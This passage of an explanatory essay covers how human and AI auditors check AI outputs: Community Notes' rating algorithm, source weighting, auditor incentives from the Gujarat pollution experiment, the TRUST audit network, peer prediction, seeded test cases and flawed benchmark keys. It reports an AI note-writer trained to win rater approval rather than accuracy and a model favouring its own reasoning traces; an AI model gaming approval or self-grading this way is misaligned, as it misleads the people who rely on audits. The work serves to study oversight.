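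An actual rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. The rater intercept measures how lenient a person is. The algorithm learns the viewpoints, which are positive or negative numbers, from who approves of which notes, without asking about anyone's politics. The product of a rater's viewpoint and a note's viewpoint raises the predicted rating if their signs match and lowers it if they differ. The note intercept is the approval that leniency and shared viewpoint don't explain, and it determines whether the public sees the note.

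The algorithm fits values that predict the actual ratings well, but it penalises large values. The penalty is five times as high for intercepts as for viewpoints, so the algorithm attributes approval to viewpoint where possible.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.4 and ten people rate a note. None is unusually strict or lenient, and each has a viewpoint of +1 or −1. With those values held fixed, the best fit under the published penalties is:

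| Ratings | Note viewpoint | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Ten helpful, all from the +1 side | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Five helpful from the +1 side, five unhelpful from the −1 side | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Five helpful from each side | 0 | 0.59 |

In the first row, the ratings are 0.6 above the mean, and the viewpoint term accounts for five-sixths of that gap because it is penalized less than the intercept. In the third row, a viewpoint term that raised the predictions for one side would lower them for the other, so only the intercept can account for approval from both. The intercept threshold for public display in 2022 was 0.40, so only the third note would have passed, although the first also had unanimous support.

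The 2022 version also removed raters whose early ratings had matched the eventual outcome less than 66% of the time, and then ran the model again. This filter and a similar one for people whose own notes did badly removed about half of all raters and ratings. Like the Dawid–Skene algorithm, the filter on early ratings can penalise someone who is right when most others are wrong.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that rating became less polarised after the switch. The company had announced the change to contributors in a banner, so some may have rated differently because they knew the rule.

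X has since changed many details. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a note now needs about ten ratings to become "Helpful" and five to become "Not Helpful". AI systems have been able to write notes since September 2025, but only people's ratings decide which notes the public sees. An AI writer must first pass automated checks on 50 notes, including a check for working links. Its daily limit then rises with its net success rate, from 50 notes at 10% to 500 at 20%. Collaborative Notes began in February 2026, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). In this feature, X's Grok model writes a draft and revises it using contributors' ratings and suggestions.

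### Accuracy, speed and coverage of the notes

The notes appear to be accurate on at least some subjects. Miller and colleagues, who work on the programme, cite an outside study that found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. This finding does not show how accurate notes are on subjects where the evidence is less settled.

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked for the company, tested whether the notes change readers' minds. In one survey, people who saw a note chosen by the new type of model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by the old 84% rule, and 26% for notes chosen by the final model in a later survey. These figures measure how well the notes persuade readers, so they support the selection method only to the extent that the notes were correct.

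Speed and coverage are much weaker. Mohammadi and colleagues analysed 1.6 million notes from the programme's first four years. Only 8.3% became "Helpful", and 87.7% never received enough agreement for a verdict. Of the posts with a proposed note, 13.55% got a helpful one. Notes took 26 hours on average to appear, by which time most readers of a misleading post will have seen it.

AI writers have increased the supply of helpful notes. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. One AI writer, run by the same company as the programme, wrote 52% of the helpful notes in June 2026. Its developers trained parts of it to predict which notes raters will approve. This saves the volunteers' time but makes approval weaker evidence of accuracy, because training can raise a system's approval rate without making its notes more accurate.

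Organised groups can also try to influence the ratings. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers whose owner asked them to rate a note as unhelpful. The note, which had been public, lost that status about a day after it was proposed, though this does not prove the request was the cause.

A medication audit could use the same formula to rate sources instead of notes. The viewpoint term might separate hospital pharmacists from community pharmacists, and a source would then need approval from both groups to get a high score. But estimating each person's viewpoint takes many ratings, and the 2022 model left out anyone who had given fewer than ten. A panel of six pharmacists is too small for this method to reveal much, so the organiser would do better to recruit from both groups and compare their average ratings.

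### Turning ratings into weights

An organiser combining sources that disagree needs to know how often each is right. Auditors can estimate this by checking a random sample of each source's claims on one subject against primary evidence. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes having AI do similar checks on the past statements of public figures and organisations. A rating such as 75 out of 100 does not mean that 75% of a source's claims are true.

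If a source is right with probability p on yes-or-no questions, its weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A source that is right half the time gets a weight of 0, because its answer carries no information. At 60% the weight is 0.41, at 70% it is 0.85 and at 90% it is 2.20. The organiser adds up the weights on each side and picks the answer with the larger total. This is the best rule if the sources err independently, each is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no, and both answers were equally likely beforehand.

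Suppose a national drug reference that is right 90% of the time warns against a combination of drugs, and five health websites that are each right 60% of the time list it as safe. The reference has a weight of 2.20 and the websites have a combined weight of 2.03, so the service advises against the combination. If a panel wrongly rates each website at 70%, their combined weight rises to 4.24 and the service advises that the combination is safe.

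| How the organiser treats the five websites | Their total weight | Calculated probability that the reference is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, right 60% of the time | 2.03 | 54% |
| Independent, wrongly rated at 70% | 4.24 | 12% |
| Copies of one page that is right 60% of the time | 0.41 | 86% |

Even with the correct ratings, the totals are nearly tied, so a much smaller mistake would reverse the result. The websites outweigh the reference once the panel rates each of them at 61%. Few audits can measure accuracy that precisely. If auditors check 100 claims from a website that is right 60% of the time, their estimate will typically be within about 10 percentage points of the true figure, and narrowing that margin to 3 points takes about 1,000 claims. When the totals are this close, the service should tell the patient that sources conflict and refer the question to a pharmacist.

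### When sources copy one another

The third row of the table covers the case where four of the websites copied their advice from the fifth. The five then provide only one piece of evidence, so the reference should easily outweigh them. An organiser who counts them separately will mistake repetition for confirmation. This is the same problem as correlated errors among auditors, except that a web page can have thousands of copies.

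Copying is common for innocent reasons. Newspapers reprint agency stories, and health sites summarise the same leaflet. Wikipedia makes the problem harder to see, because AI systems cite it heavily and it is among the sources Community Notes contributors cite most. A claim that appears in an AI answer, a note and a Wikipedia article may rest on a single newspaper report. The sourcing can even become circular if a journalist takes an unsourced claim from Wikipedia and a Wikipedia editor later cites the journalist's article to support it.

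Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared facts, since accurate sources will agree anyway. If five websites give the same wrong dose with the same misspelt drug name, they almost certainly have a common origin. Auditors can also compare publication dates and follow each page's references back to the original. Forethought suggests software that would trace claims this way and detect circular citations, but it is a design proposal, not a tested tool.

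Once auditors have found a group of copies, the organiser can give the whole group the weight of its original. A website that checked the original claim before repeating it deserves some extra weight, though less than an independent source.

### Does source rating import political bias?

Critics argue that raters favour outlets that share their politics, and that an AI system that uses their ratings will spread this bias to all its users. Wojcik and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of Republicans expected fact-checkers to favour one side. Yang's study gives the critics some support, since right-leaning outlets received at most 1.2% of news citations from any provider. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, many models also favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, partly because of the outlet's name on the article.

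Unequal citation does not prove bias, because outlets may differ in accuracy. Yang's quality scores cannot settle whether a system is biased, because critics object to this kind of rating. Agreement between sets of expert ratings does not answer that objection, because experts with similar politics could agree and still be biased. A better answer is Pennycook and Rand's finding that Republicans and Democrats, rating separately, both put mainstream outlets above partisan and fabricated ones, although they differed on how much trust mainstream outlets deserved.

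Training already leads models to favour some sources, so a system would not become neutral by refusing to rate them. Khan's models favoured some outlets even though nobody gave them a list. An explicit rating at least lets outsiders see how much weight each source gets and challenge it.

An organiser can test a panel for bias by hiding the outlets' names. Auditors with differing politics check random claims from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets without knowing which outlet made each claim. Another group rates the outlets by name. If two outlets do equally well on the anonymous claims but one gets a lower named rating, the named ratings reflect something besides accuracy. The test cannot detect bias in an outlet's choice of stories, so that has to be judged separately.

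Requiring approval from both sides, as Community Notes does, protects against one-sided ratings, but it also blocks accurate information that one side rejects. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research finding that accurate notes on more polarising subjects were less likely to reach "Helpful" status. *Community Notes* (2025) adds that this kind of algorithm does not correct bias by omission, because raters can only approve notes that someone has written.

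When a service answers questions about drug interactions, its sources are more likely to have commercial or national biases than partisan ones. A manufacturer may play down a side effect on its website, and a guideline written for one country may recommend a drug that doctors in another avoid. The panel can record who funds each source and which patients it was written for, and rate the source separately for each subject.

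## Keeping auditors independent across a network

If the medication service's developer pays the pharmacists who audit it, they have a reason to approve its answers. Pharmacists who can see each other's votes also have a reason to copy them. How strong these incentives are depends on who picks the auditors, who pays them, who assigns the cases and who sees the results.

### Three ways to run a panel

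Either the developer or an outside body, such as a regulator or an association of hospitals, can run the panel. In an open network, anyone with the right credentials can join, and software organises the work.

| | Developer's panel | Outside body's panel | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the auditors | The developer | The body, from a register | Software, by lottery among members |
| Pays them | The developer | The body, for example from a levy on developers | The network, from fees that developers pay |
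| Assigns the cases | The developer | The body, ideally from the service's full log | Software, from what developers submit |
| Sees the results | The developer, which decides what to publish | The body and the developer at the same time | Anyone, though the cases may stay secret |

A panel run by the developer is the quickest to set up. The developer has the logs, knows when a prompt has changed and can fix a fault the same day. OpenAI's clinician reviews and Spring Health's test of responses to suicide risk both used this kind of panel. But the developer can drop a strict auditor, send the panel easy cases or withhold a bad result without outsiders knowing.

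An outside body takes these powers away only if it draws the cases itself, because a developer that chooses which 2,000 answers to hand over can shape the result even when the auditors are honest. The body may also get slower access to the system, and it may be lenient with an industry whose levy pays its staff. An open network depends less on any single organisation, but that makes it harder to say who is responsible for a wrong verdict.

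### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these choices comes from audits of factory pollution. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 factories a year, and barred audit firms from keeping a factory for more than three years in a row. Despite these rules, auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). At most factories, taking the measurements cost more than that, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

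Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with the regulator that covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, 233 of them moved to a new scheme, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- A random draw decided which auditor each factory had to use.
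- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of each auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Each reading had a 20% chance of such a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by the back-checks.

Under the old scheme, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, many of them only just below it. Under the new scheme, that share was 23 percentage points lower, a reduction of about 80%. Some auditors worked under both schemes at once, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each auditor's reports under the two schemes. So the new terms seem to have changed how auditors behaved, rather than attracting more honest ones.

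Factories under the new scheme also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The cuts were largest at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. 3ie reports that the regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking across the whole state in January 2015.

### What carries over to AI audits

Certification, workload limits and rotation did not prevent false reports while factories chose and paid their auditors. An organiser has little reason to expect such rules to work better if the developer chooses and pays the panel. The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the factories received all four together. Duflo and colleagues have non-experimental evidence that the accuracy pay itself helped.

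Random assignment and a central pool are easy to copy, but back-checks are harder. A second reading of a factory's emissions measures a physical quantity, so a large gap between readings taken close together is good evidence of a false report. A second pharmacist gives another opinion, and if pay depends on matching it, an auditor can lose money for a correct review. An organiser can still recheck 400 of the 2,000 weekly reviews (20%), but should tie pay to the result only where the question has a documented answer, such as a maximum dose.

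The two settings also differ in why auditors get things wrong. Gujarat's auditors could have reported the truth but had a financial reason not to, while a pharmacist who sincerely believes an outdated dose limit will make the same mistake whoever pays her. The factories presumably cleaned up because the regulator would now receive reports it could act on, so a developer that faces no penalty for an unfavorable audit has less reason to respond.

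### How TRUST runs an open network

TRUST, the design whose stroke-risk example appeared at the start, replaces the regulator and its central pool with software. Huang and colleagues published it in October 2025 and expanded it in April 2026. It audits reasoning traces, the written steps by which a model reaches its answer. The system first splits each trace into segments, arranged on five levels from the overall goal down to single calculations. It then sends each segment to one of three tiers of auditors:

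| Tier | Typical work | Assumed error rate | Share of checks | Cost per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Arithmetic, running code, checking formats | 0 | 60–70% | $0.001–0.01 |
| Language models | Logical consistency, ordinary reasoning steps | About 5% | 25–35% | $0.01–0.10 |
| Human experts | Hard or high-stakes judgements, disputes | About 30%, with up to 10% of auditors malicious | 5–10% | $1–10 |

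To join, an auditor deposits a stake, a sum of digital money that the network can confiscate. Human experts must also prove their credentials. A segment that needs human review then goes through these steps:

1. A lottery draws a committee, for example of five. An auditor's chance of selection is proportional to her stake.
2. Each auditor reads the segment and decides whether it passes or fails.
3. She adds a random number to her vote and submits a hash of the two, a short code that anyone can calculate from the original but nobody can practically reverse. Without the random number, an observer could work out the codes for "pass" and "fail" and recognise her vote.
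4. After the deadline, everyone reveals their vote and random number, and the software checks that they match the hash. An auditor who refuses to reveal her vote loses her stake for that round.
5. The segment passes if the auditors who voted "pass" hold at least 66% of the committee's stake. With equal stakes, that means four votes out of five.
6. Auditors who agreed with the outcome earn a reward and gain reputation. The others lose reputation and may have to pay a fine, which is more likely if their reputation was already low.

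A blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can alter, stores the votes and verdicts. The developer pays for the audit, and 70% of the fee goes to the auditors. As in Gujarat's new scheme, the developer has no say in choosing them. But the developer submits the traces, so it can still withhold unfavorable ones.

Sealed votes stop auditors from waiting to see how others vote and then joining the majority, but they cannot stop two auditors from agreeing on a verdict by telephone. A panel of six pharmacists can seal its votes with a web form that hides them until all six are in, provided the pharmacists trust whoever runs the form. If they do not, sealing the votes cryptographically is worth the extra effort.

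Weighting auditors by stake is harder to justify in medicine, because the money an auditor stakes is not evidence of her medical knowledge. An auditor with twice the stake is twice as likely to join a committee, and her vote there also counts for about twice as much. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that wealthy participants could come to dominate, and list a cap on stakes among the remedies.

### TRUST's experiments

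In the first experiment, Huang and colleagues used 200 reasoning traces whose steps already carried correct labels. TRUST judged 72.4% correctly. The best single language model managed 67.7%, and a majority vote of the models 68.7%. The researchers then simulated dishonest auditors by flipping some of the votes:

| Share of votes flipped | TRUST | Majority vote | TRUST's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 68.7% | 3.7 points |
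| 10% | 67.5% | 64.9% | 2.6 points |
| 20% | 63.4% | 61.4% | 2.0 points |

In Huang and colleagues' figures, TRUST's lead shrinks by almost half as corruption increases, although they conclude that the lead widens and that TRUST degrades more gracefully. At 20% corruption, the lead is also smaller than the reported spread in TRUST's result, which is 3.8 points in either direction.

A second experiment tested whether models are biased towards reasoning from their own family. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, approved its own traces at a rate 44.4 points higher than another model's. It was still the most accurate auditor tested, at 60.9%, while TRUST reached 34.1%. Huang and colleagues describe TRUST as free of bias, but their results include no bias score for it.

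The third experiment included human auditors, fifteen PhD students in computer science. They checked AI-written solutions to ten school-level maths problems, both alone and as part of TRUST with models and programs. The main measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of an auditor's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives the auditor finds. TRUST scored 0.89, the students alone scored 0.77, and no single model scored more than 0.50. TRUST's score fell to 0.40 when the researchers cut the traces into random or fixed-length pieces instead of logical steps.

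The students' Brier score, the average squared gap between an auditor's stated probability and the truth, was 0.34. Lower is better, and always answering "50%" would have scored 0.25. TRUST scored 0.074. The drop to 0.40 suggests that how an organiser divides a case can matter more than who reviews the pieces. But the study used only ten problems, and a program can check most of the arithmetic in them, so it is weak evidence of how pharmacists would perform on drug interactions. The April version mentions 30 participants without describing a new design.

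### Checking the mathematics

Huang and colleagues give a worked example for a committee of five human auditors. Honest auditors are wrong 30% of the time, 10% of auditors are malicious and always vote wrongly, and a verdict needs four correct votes. They put the chance of a correct verdict at 84.7%, but their own formula gives less than half of that. Each seat votes correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so:

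chance of at least four correct votes = 5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 + 0.63⁵ = 0.291 + 0.099 = 0.39

A simple majority, with three correct votes out of five, would be right 73% of the time. A quorum of four would reach 84.7% only if honest auditors were wrong no more than about 5% of the time.

The 39% applies to sound segments, where a correct vote is a "pass". A faulty segment gets through only if at least four auditors wrongly pass it:

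| Votes needed to pass a segment | Sound segments that pass | Faulty segments that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Four of five | 39% | 7% |
| Three of five | 73% | 27% |

TRUST's quorum therefore stops most faults but also blocks most sound work. On the 2,000 random answers in the running example, a committee with these error rates would block about 19 of the 20 harmful answers and about 1,200 of the 1,980 sound ones.

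Larger committees would eventually make this worse, because the share of correct votes tends towards 63%, below the 66% a segment needs to pass. With 100 auditors, a sound segment would pass about 30% of the time, and with 1,000 about 3%. Huang and colleagues show that errors fall exponentially as a committee grows, but their proof assumes a simple majority and no malicious auditors.

The safety guarantee is also narrower than its name suggests. A trace passes if the segments that pass carry enough of the total weight, and Huang and colleagues recommend a threshold between 55% and 75%. Their theorem limits the chance that a valid trace fails the audit, but not the chance that a faulty trace passes, which is the error that would harm a patient. The October version does plot a false positive rate, but only for one set of assumptions.

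A trace with 20 equally weighted segments can pass even if one segment recommends a lethal dose and every auditor rejects it, because the other 19 can still bring the score to 95%, well above the threshold. The April version prevents this by also requiring every segment on the path to the final answer to pass, but the theorem does not cover this stricter rule. If that path included just two segments for human review, a sound trace would pass at most about 15% of the time.

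All these calculations assume that auditors err independently, but the earlier evidence on correlated errors makes this doubtful. Huang and colleagues list shared errors as a topic for future extensions and suggest using models from different families. Their assumed error rates are also uncertain. They assume that language models err on 5% of judgements, but the single models in their first experiment erred on 32% to 48%. For humans, they use the same 30% error rate for sound and faulty segments, whereas the pharmacist in the running example is wrong on 30% of harmful answers and 5% of sound ones.

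A second part of the theorem promises that honest auditors will almost certainly make a profit and malicious ones a loss. In the worked example, a vote with the consensus earns 6 units, and a vote against it costs 8 units if the network imposes a fine, which happens at most half the time. A malicious auditor supposedly loses 4 units per segment. That figure assumes that the consensus is always right. In a committee of five with the error rates above, an auditor who always votes wrongly would still be on the majority's side about 47% of the time:

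average earnings = 0.47 × 6 − 0.53 × 0.5 × 8 = about +0.7 units per segment

An honest auditor would earn more, about 3.4 units, but the saboteur would not be driven out by losses.

### Why paying for agreement rewards conformity

Suppose three pharmacists review the random sample and each earns a bonus for every answer on which she agrees with the majority. A pharmacist with the accuracy assumed in the running example would earn the bonus on about 95% of the answers, but someone who passed every answer unread would earn it on more than 99%, because the majority rarely flags anything.

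The bonus also discourages the flags the audit most needs. When a pharmacist flags a randomly drawn answer, an equally good colleague will also flag it only about 13% of the time. If she is the only one to notice that the patient has kidney disease, she will lose the bonus for saying so, and in TRUST she will also lose reputation and perhaps money. After a few such cases, a sensible auditor will try to predict the other auditors' verdicts instead of looking for errors.

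Huang and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They estimate that 70% to 85% of reasoning segments are correct, so an auditor who approves everything can look accurate for a long time. They warn that if many auditors do this, the rate at which faulty segments pass could nearly double. They propose planting segments with known errors of varying difficulty and looking for auditors whose approval rate stays the same on easy and hard segments. Planted errors catch auditors who do not read the segments, but on ordinary segments an auditor who disagrees with all the others is still penalised, even when right.

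### Honest reports without an answer key

Economists have designed payments that reward honesty even when nobody knows the right answer. In peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, an auditor's pay depends on how well her verdict predicts a colleague's. For the random sample, it would work like this:

1. The organiser uses the base rate and the auditors' error rates to calculate how likely the colleague is to flag an answer. The chance is 13% if the first auditor flagged it and 5% if she passed it.
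2. The first auditor gives her verdict, and the organiser converts it into the matching forecast.
3. Once the colleague has voted, the organiser scores the forecast, with an outcome of 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass:

score = 1 − (forecast − outcome)²

On average, this formula gives the highest score to a forecast that matches the auditor's real belief. A pharmacist who has found a fault believes there is a 13% chance that her colleague will flag it too, so reporting the fault gives her the best expected score even though she thinks her colleague probably won't flag it.

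The incentive is weak when faults are rare, because 13% and 5% are close together. Hiding a flag would lower her expected score by only about 0.006. For hiding it to cost her £1 on average, the organiser would have to let the payment for each answer vary by about £160. In the mixed sample described earlier, where 12% of the answers are harmful, a variation of about £6 would be enough.

Collusion is a more serious weakness. If every auditor passed every case without reading it, each would score 0.997, compared with an average of 0.947 for honest work. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published a method that removes this advantage. It rewards two auditors for agreeing on the same case, then subtracts how often their verdicts agree on different cases. Auditors who pass everything agree equally often on both, so they earn nothing. In the mixed sample, honest auditors agree about 9 percentage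 points more often on the same case than on different cases, and this difference determines their pay.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, does not require the organiser to know the base rate or the error rates. Each auditor gives her own verdict and estimates what share of the others will give each verdict. The main part of her score rewards verdicts that turn out to be more common than the group predicted:

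score for a verdict = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

If 30% of pharmacists flag an answer and the group predicted 15% on average, each pharmacist who flagged it scores ln(0.30 / 0.15), or 0.69, and each who passed it scores ln(0.70 / 0.85), or −0.19. Auditors also earn points for predicting the shares accurately. The method relies on people's tendency to think a view is more common when they hold it themselves. A pharmacist who has noticed a drug interaction will expect more colleagues to notice it than one who has not. The group as a whole therefore underestimates how many will flag it, which means a minority can score higher than the majority.

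The guarantee holds for large groups whose members start from similar beliefs. In a panel of six, one vote shifts the actual share by 17 percentage points, so the scores would depend mostly on luck. Auditors also have to trust a formula that few of them will want to check.

Neither method can correct a mistake that all the auditors honestly share. Auditors could also coordinate on something easier than finding the truth, such as flagging every long answer, and peer prediction would reward them for it. For a small professional panel, Gujarat's combination of a flat fee and independent rechecks is simpler and has supporting field evidence.

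### Confidentiality and lost context

Developers may want to keep reasoning traces secret because a competitor could use them to train a copy of the model. TRUST therefore encrypts each segment of a trace separately, and an auditor can open only the segments she reviews and those they directly depend on. The network also mixes traces from several developers so that she cannot tell whose work she is reading. Splitting traces also makes it harder for a developer to find and reward a friendly auditor.

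The drawback is that auditors can miss faults that appear only when segments are read together. One segment might state that ibuprofen relieves knee pain, and another that the patient takes warfarin. Both statements are true, so two auditors who each see only one would pass them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that errors spanning several segments may escape when each segment looks valid by itself, and they rely on the recorded links between segments to limit the problem. These links cannot help when the model leaves out a step. In the stroke-risk example, the skipped age rule would have no segment, so no auditor would review it.

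Missing context also makes auditors less consistent, as the HealthBench data showed. An organiser who split a complete case would create that problem deliberately.

Splitting a case into segments does not reliably protect patients either, since a single segment can contain an age, a rare diagnosis and a home town. For a medication service, the organiser could instead remove identifying details, have auditors sign confidentiality agreements and show them the whole case on a system that does not allow copying. This reveals little of the developer's confidential information, because the patient has already seen the answer. The service's internal reasoning and source weights are more sensitive, so most auditors could see only segments of them, while one or two under stricter agreements read the complete trace to look for contradictions and missing steps.

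## Testing the auditors and the panel

Random assignment, flat fees and sealed votes remove reasons to approve a bad answer, but they do not measure how many bad answers the auditors catch. The running example used assumed values of 0.70 for sensitivity and 0.95 for specificity. In a real audit, the organiser has to measure both, and keep measuring them as the staff, the rubric and the AI system change.

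### Seeded cases

A seeded case has a known answer, and the organiser mixes it unmarked into the queue. If the pharmacists receive 50 seeded answers with known faults and flag 35, their estimated sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 320 seeded faults. An organiser who gives six pharmacists 50 different faults each can estimate the panel's overall sensitivity fairly well but cannot rank its members, because one could easily catch 40 and another 35 by chance.

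Measuring specificity requires answers known to be sound, and many more of them. Measuring a specificity of 0.95 to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 sound answers, each confirmed by an expert. Experts have less to check if they recheck the flags auditors raise on real answers. In the running example, they would recheck only 113 flags to find the 99 false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) takes this approach to test an AI tool that looks for mistakes in research papers. The researchers reviewed every issue the tool had raised in 60 published papers to find out how often its flags were right, and planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers to find out how much it missed.

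Someone also has to read the auditor's reasons. If she flags a seeded answer for its tone but overlooks a lethal dose planted in it, she has missed the fault. She may also be right to flag something nobody planted. Ghanem cites a 2025 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which automated systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws, along with 18 real flaws that were previously unknown.

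### Making seeded cases realistic

The best seeds are usually faults that the system really produced, with the patient's details changed. Invented faults tend to be mistakes that are easy to insert, such as a wrong number. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. A seeded set containing only wrong doses would not show whether pharmacists notice a missing warning.

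The mix of faults in a test can change the result more than the auditor's skill does. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one AI reviewer caught 53.3% of planted numerical errors in astrophysics papers but only 8.9% of planted citation errors. Its sensitivity would be about 44% on a set with four numerical errors for every citation error, and about 18% if the proportions were reversed. Most systems also caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. An organiser should therefore report sensitivity separately for each type and difficulty of fault.

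Seeds should also fall on the questions where the system tends to go wrong. Ghanem explains why with a model from research on software reliability:

share of answers that are faulty and missed = average fault rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when the questions that mislead the system also mislead the auditor. Suppose one question in ten is hard. The service gives harmful answers to 5.5% of hard questions and 0.5% of the others, or 1% overall. A pharmacist misses 75% of the faults in answers to hard questions and 25% of the rest. If the organiser spreads seeds evenly over all questions, the pharmacist will appear to miss 30% of faults. But 55% of the real faults are in answers to hard questions, so she actually misses 52.5% of all real faults.

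Auditors who recognise seeded cases get inflated scores. If a pharmacist recognises 20 of the 50 seeds, flags them all and catches 60% of the others, her score is 76%, although she would catch only 60% of real faults. Odd formatting or a reused patient can reveal that a case is seeded. The organiser can check for this by asking experienced colleagues to pick out the seeds from a mixture of seeded and real cases, which they should be able to do no better than chance.

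Auditors should know that seeds exist, but not when they will appear or how many there are, because expecting errors could change how carefully they check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a reviewer of financial briefs, some of which contained one wrong figure, such as another company's result or a number with transposed digits. The prompt set the time needed to look up a figure at three minutes and the time lost to a missed error at ten hours. The model looked up more figures when the prompt gave a higher error rate. The experiment did not test people, but a pharmacist who knows that this is test week has a similar reason to work harder.

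The organiser must remove seeded answers from any estimate of the system's fault rate, and make sure that no patient receives one.

### Repeat cases

Showing an auditor the same case twice separates noise from professional disagreement. If the case is seeded, it can also show why she misses faults. Changing the case's superficial details makes it harder for her to remember her first verdict.

Suppose two pharmacists each catch 70% of faults, and both review every fault twice. The first has a 30% chance of missing a fault each time she sees it, so she gives the same verdict twice on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the faults. The second always misses the same 30%, so she repeats every verdict. A second look would help the first pharmacist, but the second needs training or a colleague who can spot the faults she misses.

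Random cases are less useful for this purpose because nearly all of them are sound. Even the first pharmacist would repeat her verdict on about 90% of them if her false alarms were random too. The organiser should repeat a deliberate mix of faulty, borderline and sound cases and report each group separately.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Two separate reviews of the same cases can produce an estimate of the faults that neither reviewer found. Ecologists use the same method to count animals by catching, marking and recatching them. Suppose pharmacist A finds 30 real faults, pharmacist B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. B found 18 of A's 30 faults, or 60%. If B also found 60% of all the faults, there must be 24 / 0.60 = 40 of them:

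estimated total = A's faults × B's faults / shared faults = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together they found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different faults, so there are probably about four that neither found. From chance alone, the total could be as high as about 45.

The calculation works only on confirmed faults. In the random sample of 2,000 answers, two auditors would each flag about 113 answers, with about 15 flagged by both. Putting these unconfirmed flags into the formula would give an estimate of about 870 harmful answers instead of 20.

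It also assumes that A finding a fault does not change B's chance of finding it. If both learned the same outdated dose limit, both might miss ten further faults. Their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 40, although the true total would be 50. Working separately does not prevent this. Ghanem cites an experiment in which 27 programs, written independently to one specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, so an organiser should treat it as a minimum and choose reviewers with different training.

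### Correcting the flag rate

In the running example, correcting the 5.65% flag rate for the auditors' errors gave a base rate of 1%. The result depends heavily on specificity. If the organiser had measured it as 0.94, the same flags would give about −0.5%, which is impossible. Sensitivity matters far less:

| Sensitivity used | Specificity used | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.0% |
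| 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.9% |
| 0.70 | 0.94 | −0.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.96 | 2.5% |

Each point of error in specificity shifts the estimate by about one and a half points, which is more than the base rate. To keep that error below a quarter of a point, the organiser would need to test the auditors on nearly 70,000 answers known to be sound.

Having experts review every flag a second time avoids the problem. If they confirm 14 of the 113 flags, the confirmed rate is 0.7%, and dividing by a sensitivity of 0.70 gives an estimated base rate of 1%. This calculation doesn't need the specificity, provided the experts rarely confirm a false alarm. The sensitivity interval of 56% to 81% from the 50 seeded faults gives a base rate between about 0.9% and 1.25%, before allowing for chance variation in the sample.

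### When the answer key is wrong

All these tests depend on somebody knowing which answers are faulty. But expert-checked answer keys are often wrong in benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare AI models.

SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix real bugs in open-source software by running automatic tests on each fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers screened the problems after passing an entry test based on 50 hand-labelled examples. Three developers separately rated each of 1,699 problems, and a serious objection from any one of them removed the problem. This excluded 68.3% of the problems, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest. The research organisation Epoch AI later described the set's error rate as relatively low.

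OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems and another team rechecked the issues they flagged. At least 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so they rejected correct fixes.

OpenAI had picked those 138 problems because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Broken tests make a model fail, so this selection over-represents them, and the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about one in six of the 500 would be flawed, although none of the three original reviewers had raised a serious objection.

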